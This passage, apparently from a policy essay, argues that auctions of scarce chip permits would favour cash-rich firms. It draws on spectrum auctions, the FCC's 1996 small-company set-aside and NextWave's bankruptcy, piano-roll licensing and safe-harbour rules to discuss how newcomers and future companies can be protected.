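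Auctions are better at raising money than at helping newcomers. Spectrum auctions ended the waste of the mobile-phone lotteries and made companies pay for what broadcasters had received free, but an auction of scarce chip permits would favour the companies with the most cash. In 1996 the Federal Communications Commission tried to offset this advantage in its own auctions by reserving some mobile licences for smaller companies and letting them pay in instalments. The largest winner, NextWave, bid more than $4 billion and went bankrupt, and years of litigation kept its frequencies mostly out of use. Reserving a share of chip permits would require stricter checks on whether the winners could pay.

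Letting newcomers take part in the negotiations has helped those who did. The piano-roll makers who opposed Aeolian got a licence open to everyone. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Representative Lori Trahan credits criticism from the advocacy group Public Knowledge with strengthening the FRONTIER Act. But companies that don't exist yet can't take part, so they depend on rules worded generally enough to cover them, as the safe harbour later covered YouTube. A data licence open to any developer at the same percentage rate would also protect future companies.
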